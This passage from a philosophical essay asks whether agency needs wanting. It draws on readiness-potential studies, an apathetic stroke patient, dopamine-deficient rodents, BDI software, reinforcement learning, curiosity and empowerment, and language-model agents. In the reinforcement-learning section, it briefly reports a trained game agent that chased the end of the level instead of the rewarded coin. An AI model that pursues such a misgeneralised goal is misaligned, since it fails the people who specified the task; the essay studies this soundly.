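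We learn little from this about choosing, though. The students had nothing to gain from moving at one moment instead of another, and *The performance of mind* points out that they had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began. In Bratman's terms, they formed an intention when they agreed to the task and left only the exact moment open. The experiment also didn't separate willing from thinking, since unconscious brain activity could be part of either.

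Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, doubted that the build-up was a preparation for movement in the first place. They modelled it as a running total, *x*, which changes a little at each step:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. *k* is a leak that pulls *x* back down, *c* sets the size of the noise, and *ξ* is a new random number at every step. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. The push and the leak cancel out when *x* = *I*/*k*. If this level is a little below the threshold, *x* hovers around it until a run of upward steps carries *x* over the threshold by chance.

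On this model, the gradual ramp is mostly a product of averaging. Researchers look only at stretches of recording that end in a movement, and in all of those *x* must have reached the threshold, so many irregular paths average out to a smooth rise. Similarly, the average river level in the week before a flood would rise steadily, but the day the rise began isn't the day a flood became inevitable.

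Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. The same parameters then closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (*r*² = 0.96). The researchers also tested a new prediction by sometimes interrupting people with an unpredictable click that told them to press the button at once. The fastest responses tended to come when the voltage had already drifted in the direction of a readiness potential before the click. If the model is right, the commitment to move comes when *x* reaches the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report feeling the urge at about the same time, so Libet's gap would largely disappear.

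Haggard points out that the model shows only that readiness potentials could arise in this way. Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people could press a button to skip a wait that might be long. Their brain activity varied less from trial to trial before skips they chose than before skips they made on instruction. According to Haggard, the noise model could reproduce this only if the noise shrank before the chosen skips.

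A more recent experiment makes it less likely that the early build-up is a conscious intention. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, had 24 students press a key whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, the students had to keep still and say whether they had been preparing to move. Some earlier researchers had found a readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some of those people had been too close to moving to stop, so they analysed such trials separately. In the remaining trials, the build-up before the tone was not reliably related to the answers.

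These results do little to settle whether agency needs wanting. They matter more to volitionists, who trace every action to an inner act of will. If the readiness potential is an unconscious decision, a conscious act of will comes too late to start the movement. If Schurger and colleagues are right, volitionists can reply that the act of will happens when neural activity crosses the threshold for movement, but nothing in the model requires such an act.

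### Choices that matter

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. Eighteen people saw two charities on a screen and pressed a key for the left or the right one. In some blocks of trials, they chose which charity should get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

The consequential choices took an average of 2.33 seconds, compared with 0.99 seconds for the arbitrary ones. The consequential choices matched people's earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, while the arbitrary choices matched them 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary key presses but couldn't find one before the consequential presses, even though the finger movements were the same.

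The evidence that the readiness potential was absent before consequential choices is weaker than the evidence that it was smaller. One statistical test was inconclusive, and five of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope before consequential choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The readiness potential also appeared before the chosen skips in the waiting experiment, so having a reason to act doesn't always remove it. Still, the result makes it risky to generalize from wrist flexing to choosing in general.

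Maoz and colleagues explained the difference by extending Schurger's model. They gave each charity its own running total, and the first total to reach the threshold determined the choice. These are the values that best fitted the easy choices, where people clearly preferred one charity:

| | Push towards the preferred charity | Push towards the other | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
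| Arbitrary | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

When the choice mattered, the preference produced a large difference between the two pushes, but when it didn't, the pushes were nearly equal and noise mostly determined the choice. Maoz and colleagues think the two kinds of choice may depend on different parts of the brain, but the same equation describes both.

Electrical stimulation can also produce urges without any apparent reason. Haggard describes surgical patients who felt an urge to move a particular part of the body when doctors stimulated the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, although nothing moved. A stronger current there often made that body part move. Stimulating a deeper area gave patients a feeling of determination, which one described as "push harder, push harder, push harder". These feelings belong to executing, since they concern starting a movement or keeping up an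 effort, and the current could produce them without supplying a goal.

In monkeys, damage to the supplementary motor area reduced spontaneous movement but left the animals able to respond to visual signals. Damage to the nearby premotor cortex had the opposite effect. Spontaneous movements and responses to cues therefore seem to rely on partly different brain areas. But both involve processing information, so these findings don't separate willing from knowing.

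### Apathy after a stroke

Some brain injuries leave people able to move and think but much less inclined to do anything. Neurologists call this apathy or, in severe cases, abulia, from the Greek for "lack of will". *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides.

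KD recovered physically within days, but he had changed from an outgoing man into a reserved one. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving flats he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to return and cook. His IQ was in the normal range, three neurologists found nothing wrong with his strength or coordination, and he didn't meet the criteria for depression on any of three scales. He knew he had changed but seemed to show little concern.

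Adam and colleagues tested his response to money with two eye-movement tasks. In one, a target appeared on the left or the right and he had to look at it as fast as possible. Only one side paid, and the paying side changed every 10 to 14 trials. In the other, he watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look at a target. He could win up to 150 pence, but the reward shrank rapidly after the light turned green, and looking before then cost him 10 pence. It takes about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so anyone who wanted the larger rewards had to gamble on when the light would change.

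| | Time to look at paying side | Time to look at other side | Early looks at the traffic light | Average winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 ms | 219 ms | 42% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms | 236 ms | 8% | 14p |
| KD on levodopa | 206 ms (week 12) | 242 ms (week 12) | 33% (week 24) | 23p (week 24) |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms | 45% | 27p |

Before treatment, KD moved his eyes no faster when he could win money. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, he was 27 milliseconds faster to look towards the side that paid. When he stopped the drug for four weeks, the difference was no longer significant and his winnings in the traffic light task fell back to about 14 pence. He then took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, and responded to reward again. He also became more talkative and found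 a job. His score on part of an apathy questionnaire fell from 8 out of 12, which is abnormal, to a normal 4.

Practice probably can't explain the results, because they disappeared without the drug and came back with another one. But KD was a single patient, and he had no placebo for comparison. Adam and colleagues consider whether he was only avoiding risk at the traffic light, though this wouldn't explain the other task, which had no penalties. Larger studies have had similar findings. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* reports that apathetic patients are less willing than other patients to make a physical effort for a reward, particularly a small one.

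KD's case mainly concerns wanting, and perhaps executing. It shows that someone can have normal intelligence and still be much less moved by rewards than other people. KD still answered questions, took part in experiments and ate the dinners his flatmates cooked, so his case doesn't show what an agent with no wants at all would be like.

KD's cognition may also have been impaired. In their first session at the traffic light, healthy volunteers looked early more and more often as they learned how the task worked, but KD didn't. After his first dose of levodopa, his early looks rose from 14% to 43% within a session. Perhaps he had known all along what would be rewarded and hadn't cared, but perhaps he hadn't been learning from the rewards, a problem that an IQ test wouldn't necessarily detect.

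### Mice and rats without dopamine

Experiments on animals can test this more directly. In the 1990s Richard Palmiter's laboratory in Seattle bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, but gradually move and eat less, and die at about three weeks old even with food beside them. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, they eat normally and survive if given enough levodopa to restore a tenth of the normal dopamine level in the striatum, a region involved in movement and reward.

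Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tested whether mice without dopamine could learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contained food. These mice barely move, so they can't show what they know. The researchers therefore gave some of them caffeine, which makes them active without dopamine. When these mice received levodopa on a later day, they showed that they had already learned, without dopamine, where the food was. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them. Kent Berridge, in his commentary *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), agreed that dopamine was needed specifically for wanting.

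This is probably the clearest example of knowledge without the corresponding desire, but it has two weaknesses. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* (2005) describes the animals as slow and severely underactive, so they may have trouble moving as well as trouble wanting. And caffeine doesn't always reveal hidden learning. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, mice on caffeine failed to prefer a lever that produced food to one that did nothing. They may not have learned which lever worked, or they may have learned but not wanted the food enough.

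John Salamone and colleagues dealt better with the problem of movement in experiments on rats in the 1990s. One arm of a maze contained a large portion of food behind a barrier 44 centimetres high, and the other contained a smaller portion with no barrier. Healthy rats usually climbed the barrier. After the researchers depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, the rats mostly chose the smaller portion. They still chose the larger portion when there was no barrier, so they hadn't forgotten where it was or stopped preferring it. They also still climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty, so they were physically able to climb.

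Effort matters in other tasks too. Rats with similar damage press a lever about as much as usual if each press earns food, but less than usual if they have to press 16 or 64 times to earn it. In *Caffeine Modulates Food Intake Depending on the Context*, a dopamine-depleting drug changed how mice chose between options that needed different amounts of effort, but didn't change how much they ate when food was freely available. This suggests that the animals still had an appetite but had become less willing to work for food, which affects both wanting and executing.

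*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking" (pleasure), "wanting" and learning. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and researchers use these reactions to measure liking. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine react normally to both tastes and can still learn to like or dislike a new one, but they don't seek out food. Conversely, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found in 1991 that electrical stimulation could make rats eat much more without increasing their signs of pleasure.

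These findings matter for theories of desire. The hedonic theory implies that a rat that would enjoy sugar desires it, even if it never moves towards it, while the theory that desires are dispositions to act implies that the rat doesn't. The second description seems more natural, which counts against the hedonic theory. But Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than wanting in general. It is the pull of a reward or of something associated with it, such as the smell of a bakery. A person could be immune to such pulls and still want to save for retirement.

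### A slime mould and four artificial neurons

By contrast, some systems simpler than these animals appear to have purposes without much knowledge. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, uses experiments on slime moulds and bees to argue that evolution produced agency long before intelligence.

The slime mould is a single cell that can spread out in many directions. In 2018 Masashi Aono and colleagues used one to look for solutions to the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The problem quickly gets harder as cities are added, because four cities allow only 3 routes but eight allow 2,520. The researchers put the cell in the middle of a chip with many channels, each standing for a visit to a particular city at a particular point in the trip. The cell tends to grow into the channels and to withdraw from light. A computer tracked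 its shape and lit the channels that would break the rules or lengthen the trip. The cell ended up in shapes that represented reasonably short routes, and the time it took rose only in proportion to the number of cities.

However, the cell was not trying to find a short route. It had no information about cities, and much of the solution came from the computer, which turned distances into patterns of light. The cell contributed tendencies to spread and to avoid light, and some random variation in how it grew. These tendencies may amount to very simple wants, as with the bacterium that swims towards sugar. But the cell has to detect light to avoid it, so it isn't an example of agency without any cognition in the broad sense.

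Bees can learn to tell apart patterns with different numbers of shapes. Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka suggested in 2019 that this needs very little computation, because bees fly close to a pattern and inspect the shapes one by one, so they don't have to take in the whole scene at once. They simulated a network of four neurons that received the shapes one at a time as input, and it could estimate how many there were.

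This result came from a model, not from recordings of a bee's brain, which has nearly a million neurons. It shows that an ability that looks like abstract thought can be quite simple if the animal moves in the right way. But the network didn't decide to fly up to the pattern, and it had no interest in the sugar water that a bee gets for a correct answer. So it has a little cognition, but no one has identified any agency in it.

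Hossaini thinks the behaviour of both organisms comes from "metabolic impulses". That is plausible for the organisms, but he also mentions digital systems modelled on them that solved the same problems without a metabolism. We therefore can't tell from success at such a task whether a system is an agent.

### Is motivation itself a kind of cognition?

Someone who thinks cognition is enough for agency can accept these results but interpret them differently. Perhaps KD and the mice lost not a will but the ability to process information about what a reward is worth, how much effort it takes and when to act. The experiments would then separate two kinds of cognition.

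There is good evidence that brains do compute such things. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes the discovery that dopamine rises when a monkey gets a better reward than it expected and dips when an expected reward doesn't come. The signal behaves like the difference between actual and predicted reward, which learning programs also use. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports that patients with Parkinson's disease work harder for the same reward when they are on dopamine drugs, perhaps because the drugs make effort seem less burdensome and rewards more valuable.

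Salamone's rats fit this account well. Suppose a rat values the large portion at 4 and the small one at 2, and that the effort of climbing the barrier normally subtracts 1. After the rat loses dopamine, the effort subtracts 3.

| | Large portion | Other arm | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy rat, barrier | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 | Climbs |
| Depleted rat, barrier | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | Takes the small portion |
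| Depleted rat, no barrier | 4 | 2 | Takes the large portion |
| Depleted rat, barrier, other arm empty | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | Climbs |

Changing a single number reproduces the whole pattern, without any mention of willpower.

Recent studies of human brain activity also find similarities between choosing and other cognition. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, asked 49 adults to collect balloons for a party. Sometimes they could choose between two colours, and sometimes only one was available. The researchers measured two brain signals that had previously been linked to judgments about what people see. One rises before a response and the other falls. Whether or not people had a choice, both signals changed faster before quick responses, and each reached about the same level just before the key press,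 however long the person had taken. The signals didn't differ reliably between free and forced choices. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, concluded from 36 people's button presses that even the readiness potential reflects a prediction of what the action will bring about.

Picking the colour of a balloon is a minor choice, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Still, these studies make it hard to believe that the will is something other than information processing. If "cognition" means any information processing, then motivation is a kind of cognition and the reply succeeds.

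But this doesn't show that a system that perceives, models and reasons well will also have motivation. KD is evidence against that, since he scored normally on intelligence tests and still sat at home all day. Even if we call the ability he lost "cognition", it still differs from the ones he kept. We therefore can't infer a machine's motivation from how well it reasons. Experimenters have also recently found gaps between language models' knowledge and their behavior.

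It also matters what the rat's cost of 3 represents. If it is a mistaken belief about how hard the climb is, climbing the barrier a few times should correct it. If the rat judges the climb accurately but effort counts for more, the change is closer to a change in what it wants. The rat's choices alone fit both descriptions. Similarly, KD could see on the screen what earned money after each trial, but this information didn't have its usual effect on how fast he looked. A signal that represents value isn't yet a want if nothing in the system acts in response to it.

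The experiments don't show that the brain has separate organs for knowing and wanting. Haggard warns against this conclusion because the circuits that produce action run in loops, and damage at one point can disturb much of the rest. The separation is also mostly one-way. Animals can know a good deal while wanting very little, but nobody has found a creature that wants things without registering anything about them, and even the slime mould has to detect the light.

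These cases also can't fully settle whether all action requires wanting. When wanting nearly disappears, so does most behaviour, as we would expect if action depended on wanting. The mice on caffeine are a possible exception, because they ran around the maze without the dopamine that Robinson and colleagues think they needed to seek food. If they were exploring, they presumably wanted something, even if it wasn't food. If they were only restless, their running may have been no more an action than a tremor is.

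## Intentions, rewards and goals built into machines, 1987 to 2024

Neurologists study brains that have lost some of their motivation, whereas programmers can start with a program that only processes information and add whatever seems to be missing. Since the 1980s they have added stored intentions, rewards, curiosity and even components named "will". Some of these additions give the program a kind of volition, but others are volition in little more than name.

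### Belief, desire and intention in software

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) described a mobile robot with explicit records of its beliefs, desires and intentions, which its control program could both reason about and act on. Engineers call such programs belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. Creel (2005) notes in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that Georgeff and Lansky's system was first used to detect faults on NASA's Space Shuttle. The idea of intention used in BDI systems came from Bratman, who published a BDI design with David Israel and Martha Pollack in 1988.

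In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why a program might need beliefs, desires and intentions, using the example of an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. The program needs beliefs because it receives only scattered wind reports and has to estimate the wind elsewhere. It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while keeping the runway busy, and can't always achieve them all.

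A program that directs aircraft may need more than beliefs and desires, because the wind can change while it is calculating or while an aircraft is following its instructions. If the program recalculates after every change, it may spend all its time calculating, but if it always carries out its first answer, it may be following a plan that no longer works. So it stores its latest decision, which Rao and Georgeff call an intention, and reconsiders it only sometimes.

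A BDI program repeats a loop like this one:

1. It updates its beliefs, for example by correcting an aircraft's expected arrival time after a new wind report.
2. It generates options, such as slowing the aircraft, lengthening its route or making it wait.
3. It commits to one option, which becomes an intention.
4. It carries out the next step, perhaps by sending the pilot a new speed.
5. It checks whether anything has happened that should make it reconsider. If not, it keeps the intention and returns to step 1.

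Programs differ in what can end a commitment. Suppose a program is committed to booking the 9.40 flight to New York, and the airline cancels it. A program that is blindly committed, in Rao and Georgeff's terms, rejects information that conflicts with its plan and keeps trying to book the flight. A single-minded program gives up once it believes the flight no longer exists. An open-minded program also gives up if its desires change, for instance because the traveller has decided to stay at home.

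### Defining intention

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to build intention out of beliefs and goals instead of treating it as a basic ingredient. Their first step was to define a persistent goal. In notation close to that of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* when three things hold:

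P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) ≡ CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)]

In words, *x* has chosen that *p* should be true later and believes that *p* isn't true yet. And *x* won't drop the choice until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be (□ means "always"). If *p* is "the traveller has a ticket", the trip agent keeps looking until it believes that she has one or that she can never get one.

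To intend an action *a* is then to have a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) ≡ P-GOAL(*x*, DONE[*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*])

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "and then", so *x* is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. The belief clause rules out some flukes, such as the script that submits the right order by crashing. The agent didn't believe it was about to buy anything, so the purchase doesn't fulfil its intention.

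On this definition, choosing is having a goal and persisting with it, so a machine with beliefs and lasting goals can intend without a further act of will. But the definition doesn't explain what a goal is. CHOOSE is a basic term of the logic that picks out the futures the agent favours from those it believes possible. Wanting plays roughly the same role, so even this simple theory includes a counterpart of desire alongside belief.

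An agent with only a persistent goal is also fanatical. If the traveller cancels her trip, the agent would keep looking for a ticket, because she still doesn't have one and could still get one. Cohen and Levesque address this by letting an agent's intention depend on other goals and beliefs, such as the belief that she wants to travel.

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh found other faults in the theory. For example, it implies that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because the agent can't have the goal of having done what it believes it has just done. Creel and colleagues answer that an intention should include an expected result, so a lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time.

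Singh also showed that, under certain conditions, the theory implies that an agent's persistent goals come true even if the agent does nothing to achieve them. Creel and colleagues fix this by assuming that agents don't put off acting for ever, though people sometimes do. The assumption is reasonable in a specification for software, but the repaired theory then assumes execution without explaining it.

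### The Tileworld experiment

Experiments can show how often a program should reconsider its plans. Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated world for such experiments, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare "bold" agents, which finished each plan before making another, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent collected. Bold agents collected a larger share than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but a smaller share when it changed fast.

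In a made-up example, planning takes two seconds, moving one square takes one second, and the nearest hole is six squares away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 6 = 8 seconds. The cautious agent plans before every move and needs 6 × (2 + 1) = 18 seconds. If holes last for a minute, the bold agent can fill about twice as many. But if the hole disappears after three seconds, the bold agent keeps walking for another five seconds to where it was, whereas the cautious agent notices the next time it plans.

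Commitment saves effort in these programs. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering, and it wouldn't need intentions to save effort. It would be strange to conclude that such an agent couldn't act. It might still need intentions for the other purpose Bratman gave them, coordinating with others.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, takes up a part of the 1988 design that Bratman, Israel and Pollack left unfinished. Their program ignores options that conflict with its current plans unless a "filter override" lets one through. The filter is only useful if it takes less computation than a full comparison, so it will sometimes make mistakes. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no computation. The trip agent, for example, might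 ignore all other flights unless one costs less than $200.

Some philosophers think intentions are combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to an engineer, because intentions have their own role in the program either way. That seems right, but it means a working belief-desire-intention (BDI) program isn't evidence for either side of the dispute.

### Is a reward a desire?

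In reinforcement learning, programmers don't have to write out what the program should do. The program tries actions and receives a number after each one, called the reward. From these numbers it learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Many such programs also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. If the program knows where every action leads, the value of a situation *s* under the best policy is

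*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for action *a*, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a cleaning robot is standing in a hall. The kitchen is one step to the left. To the right is a one-way passage, which pays nothing itself but leads to the study. The run ends when the robot has cleaned either room. With γ = 0.9, two reward schemes give these results:

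| Reward for kitchen | Reward for study | Value of going left | Value of going right | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Right |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | Left |

In both cases the robot has the same map and makes the same predictions about where each door leads. Only the reward is different. The robot's choice also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.3, the study would be worth only 3 from the hall under the first scheme, and the robot would go left.

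The reward signal is a poor candidate for the robot's desire. It is a number that arrives after the action, and engineers often switch it off when training ends, yet the trained robot still heads for the study. If the signal were the robot's desire, switching it off would remove the desire without changing what the robot does.

A better suggestion is that rewards cause desires, much as the taste of cake leads a child to want more of it. The resulting desire may not match the reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and still ran to the far end, which suggests that any desire it had was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

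The robot may have wanted nothing, and the reward may only have shaped its behaviour. This is plausible for the simplest policies, which can be tables with entries such as "in the hall, go right". One way to test for more than a habit is to change what an action leads to. If someone else has already cleaned the study, going there now earns nothing. A robot that plans with its map, once told this, calculates that going right is worth 0 and goes left at once. A robot that only stores a value for each action has to make unrewarded trips before its values fall. If it starts with values of 9 for going right and 10 for entering the study, and each experience moves a stored value halfway towards the latest result, it will make four such trips before it tries the kitchen.

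The planning robot has one state that represents where the doors lead and another that represents the value of each outcome, and it combines them to choose. These states are a reasonable basis for crediting it with a belief and a desire, at least if desires are dispositions to act rather than feelings.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a similar case for agency. In 2022 Butlin contrasted reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns to give the correct output for each input, such as the right label for a photograph. A reinforcement learner can also learn to use the effects of one output on later inputs. For example, a robot can learn to enter a passage that brings no reward itself because of where it leads. Butlin therefore counts reinforcement learners, but not supervised learners, as agents. In a 2024 paper Butlin added that systems that use a model to search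 ahead can do something it is reasonable to call acting for reasons.

The obvious objection is that the designer set the reward. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in May 2026 where Clémence Bergerot of Humboldt University applied Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency to reinforcement learning. Bergerot found rudimentary forms of all three, but noted that designers specify the goals, fix the boundary between the agent and its environment, and limit what the agent can do. At the same event, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing.

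The objection is strong against the claim that the robot has self-determination, and some biologists treat it as an objection in principle to any agency in machines. It is weaker against the claim that the robot wants something, since Hobbes's thirsty man also wanted a drink without having chosen his thirst.

### Curiosity and control

A program can depend less on its designer's list of goals if it is rewarded for something about its own learning, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. A common version rewards the program whenever its predictions turn out wrong, so that it seeks out what it can't yet predict. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 simulated environments, including many video games, without rewarding the programs for the score. The programs often made good progress anyway, partly because dying in a game sends the player back to a familiar beginning, where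 the program predicts well and so earns little reward.

The researchers also put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel to a random picture. Random pictures are impossible to predict, so the program kept getting rewards from the television and became much slower at learning to reach the goal. A curious child would probably get tired of the random pictures. The program was maximising its prediction error, which usually but not always leads to learning.

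A curious program's goals depend on what it already knows, so its designer can't list them in advance. That brings the program somewhat closer to having ends of its own. But the designer still chose to reward surprise, and calling that reward "intrinsic" means only that it doesn't come from an outside task.

Empowerment is a more abstract idea, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses next:

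*E*(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*I* is the amount of information that the action *A* carries about the next sensed state *S*′, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could pick its actions. When each action always has the same result from a given state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can stay put or move one square in four directions can reach five squares from the middle of a room, which gives 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. In a locked cupboard the size of one square it can reach only one, which gives zero bits.

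But an agent's control is distinct from its goals. A robot moving at random in the middle of the room has exactly as much empowerment as one passing through on its way to the charger, because the measure depends on what each could do. Conversely, a prisoner can long to go home and have very little control. According to Facal, Bergerot makes a version of this point: empowerment gives more information about an agent's influence on its environment but shifts attention away from its goals.

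A designer can make empowerment a robot's reward, which gives the robot something like a want. It will go to the middle of the room to keep its options open. People sometimes want options for their own sake too, as some misers want money. But most of us want options because we might use them for something else, and the robot has no other goals.

### Components named "will"

Some designs include a separate component for volition. Serov (2022), in *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*, divides a robot's control system into perceptual, motor, intelligent, emotional and volitional components. The volitional component coordinates the others and allocates energy. The emotional component helps to decide which need should dominate, so most of the wanting seems to happen there rather than in the volitional component. If the volitional component kept allocating energy to a difficult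 task when easier ones competed for it, it would supply something like executing, but Serov reports no experiment that would show this.

*Purposeful and Operation-based Cognitive System for AGI* (2023) treats will as an extra variable in a system's models of the world. A main will produces smaller ones, level by level, until the lowest level is a list of actions. Someone who wants to be in New York, for instance, aims to buy a ticket, and therefore to open the airline's website. This is a sensible way to organise a plan. But the paper also describes gravity as a fixed kind of will, on the grounds that causation is a lower form of purpose. On that view even a falling stone carries out a will, so having a will doesn't distinguish agents from anything else.

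The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this sort of labelling in 1976. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may fool himself into thinking that it understands, so McDermott suggested renaming it G0034 and checking whether it still impresses anyone. Renaming Serov's volitional component "scheduler" leaves the design unchanged but makes the reason for calling it a will much less obvious. The planning robot does better on this test, because changing the number attached to the study changes which way the robot goes, whatever we call that number.

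John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, offered a more permissive rule. As Creel quotes him, it is legitimate to ascribe wants or free will to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". By this rule, we can say that a robot wants to clean the study if it will look for another route when we block the passage, but not if it will just stop.

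### A scale for machine volition

In *Assessing Machine Volition*, a paper from the mid-2000s, Chadderdon treats a machine's will as a matter of degree. The paper defines volition as "the capacity for adaptive decision-making" and ranks systems on a scale of four levels with 13 sublevels. An examiner starts at the bottom and asks one question per sublevel until the answer is no.

| Level | What the sublevels add | Examples |
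|---|---|---|
| 0: no volition | Acting spontaneously; reacting to surroundings | Rocks, clocks, running car engines |
| 1: instinct | Approaching or avoiding things; switching between sets of goals | Thermostats, insects, Pac-Man ghosts |
| 2: contained self | Learning; short-term memory; long-term memory; considering options before acting | Many animals |
| 3: extended self | Social signals; handling objects; language; writing | Dogs, apes, humans |

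A Pac-Man ghost reaches the second step of level 1 because it normally chases the player but flees after the player eats a power pellet. Chadderdon placed the most advanced AI of the time around the first step of level 2, with robots such as Sony's Aibo dog, which learned from praise and scolding.

The scale introduces goals at level 1, and nearly everything above that is memory, reasoning, social skill or language. So it mostly measures how much cognition serves a system's goals. KD, the apathetic stroke patient, would score as high as anyone, although he had lost much of what neurologists mean by will. A scale like this can't be used to show that cognition is enough for volition, because that assumption is already built into the definition.

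The order of the questions also causes trouble. Chadderdon suggests that a chess program might rank with rocks, since it often sits idle until someone presses a key. The trip agent also waits for an instruction, so it could fail the first test, even though it compares options, uses language and keeps written notes. An examiner who began the assessment after the instruction arrived might place it near the top. Abilities don't have to appear in the same order in machines as in animals, and a single scale has no good place for a system that has the higher abilities without the lower ones.

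### What language-model agents kept

The designers of language-model agents kept the loop. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues got a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up, using each result in the next round of reasoning. Agents like the residents of Smallville also keep files that look a lot like the records in a BDI system.

Most language-model agents have no separate rule for commitment. In a BDI program, code determines when the program may reopen a decision. In a typical language-model agent, the plan is a piece of text that the model reads along with everything else on each pass, and the model may follow it or write a new one. Experimenters therefore have to test how well such agents stick to their goals. Programmers no longer have to supply a library of plans in advance, as they did for Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, because the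 model can write a plan for a situation that nobody foresaw. The trade-off from Tileworld remains, because every round of reasoning takes time and costs money.

Companies now use reward mostly in training, before the agent starts work. They first train a model to predict text, which is closer to supervised learning, and then use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. The second stage gives the model a better claim to agency than the first, by Butlin's distinction. But the trip agent normally gets no reward for buying the ticket. If it wants the traveller to reach New York, that want has to consist of her instruction and the agent's habits from training.

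According to Facal, Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University told the 2026 symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in text. Her warning against inferring a mind from humanlike behaviour is a good one for anyone impressed by an agent that writes "I want to find her a flight". But it doesn't settle how to describe the agent's stored goal, since editing that goal changes what the agent buys.

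Curiosity and empowerment played little part in the language-model agents of 2024. The trip agent's loop, for example, ends when it has its booking confirmation, and it doesn't explore what else is in New York.

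## Does a will need a living body? The biologists' argument, 2019 to 2026

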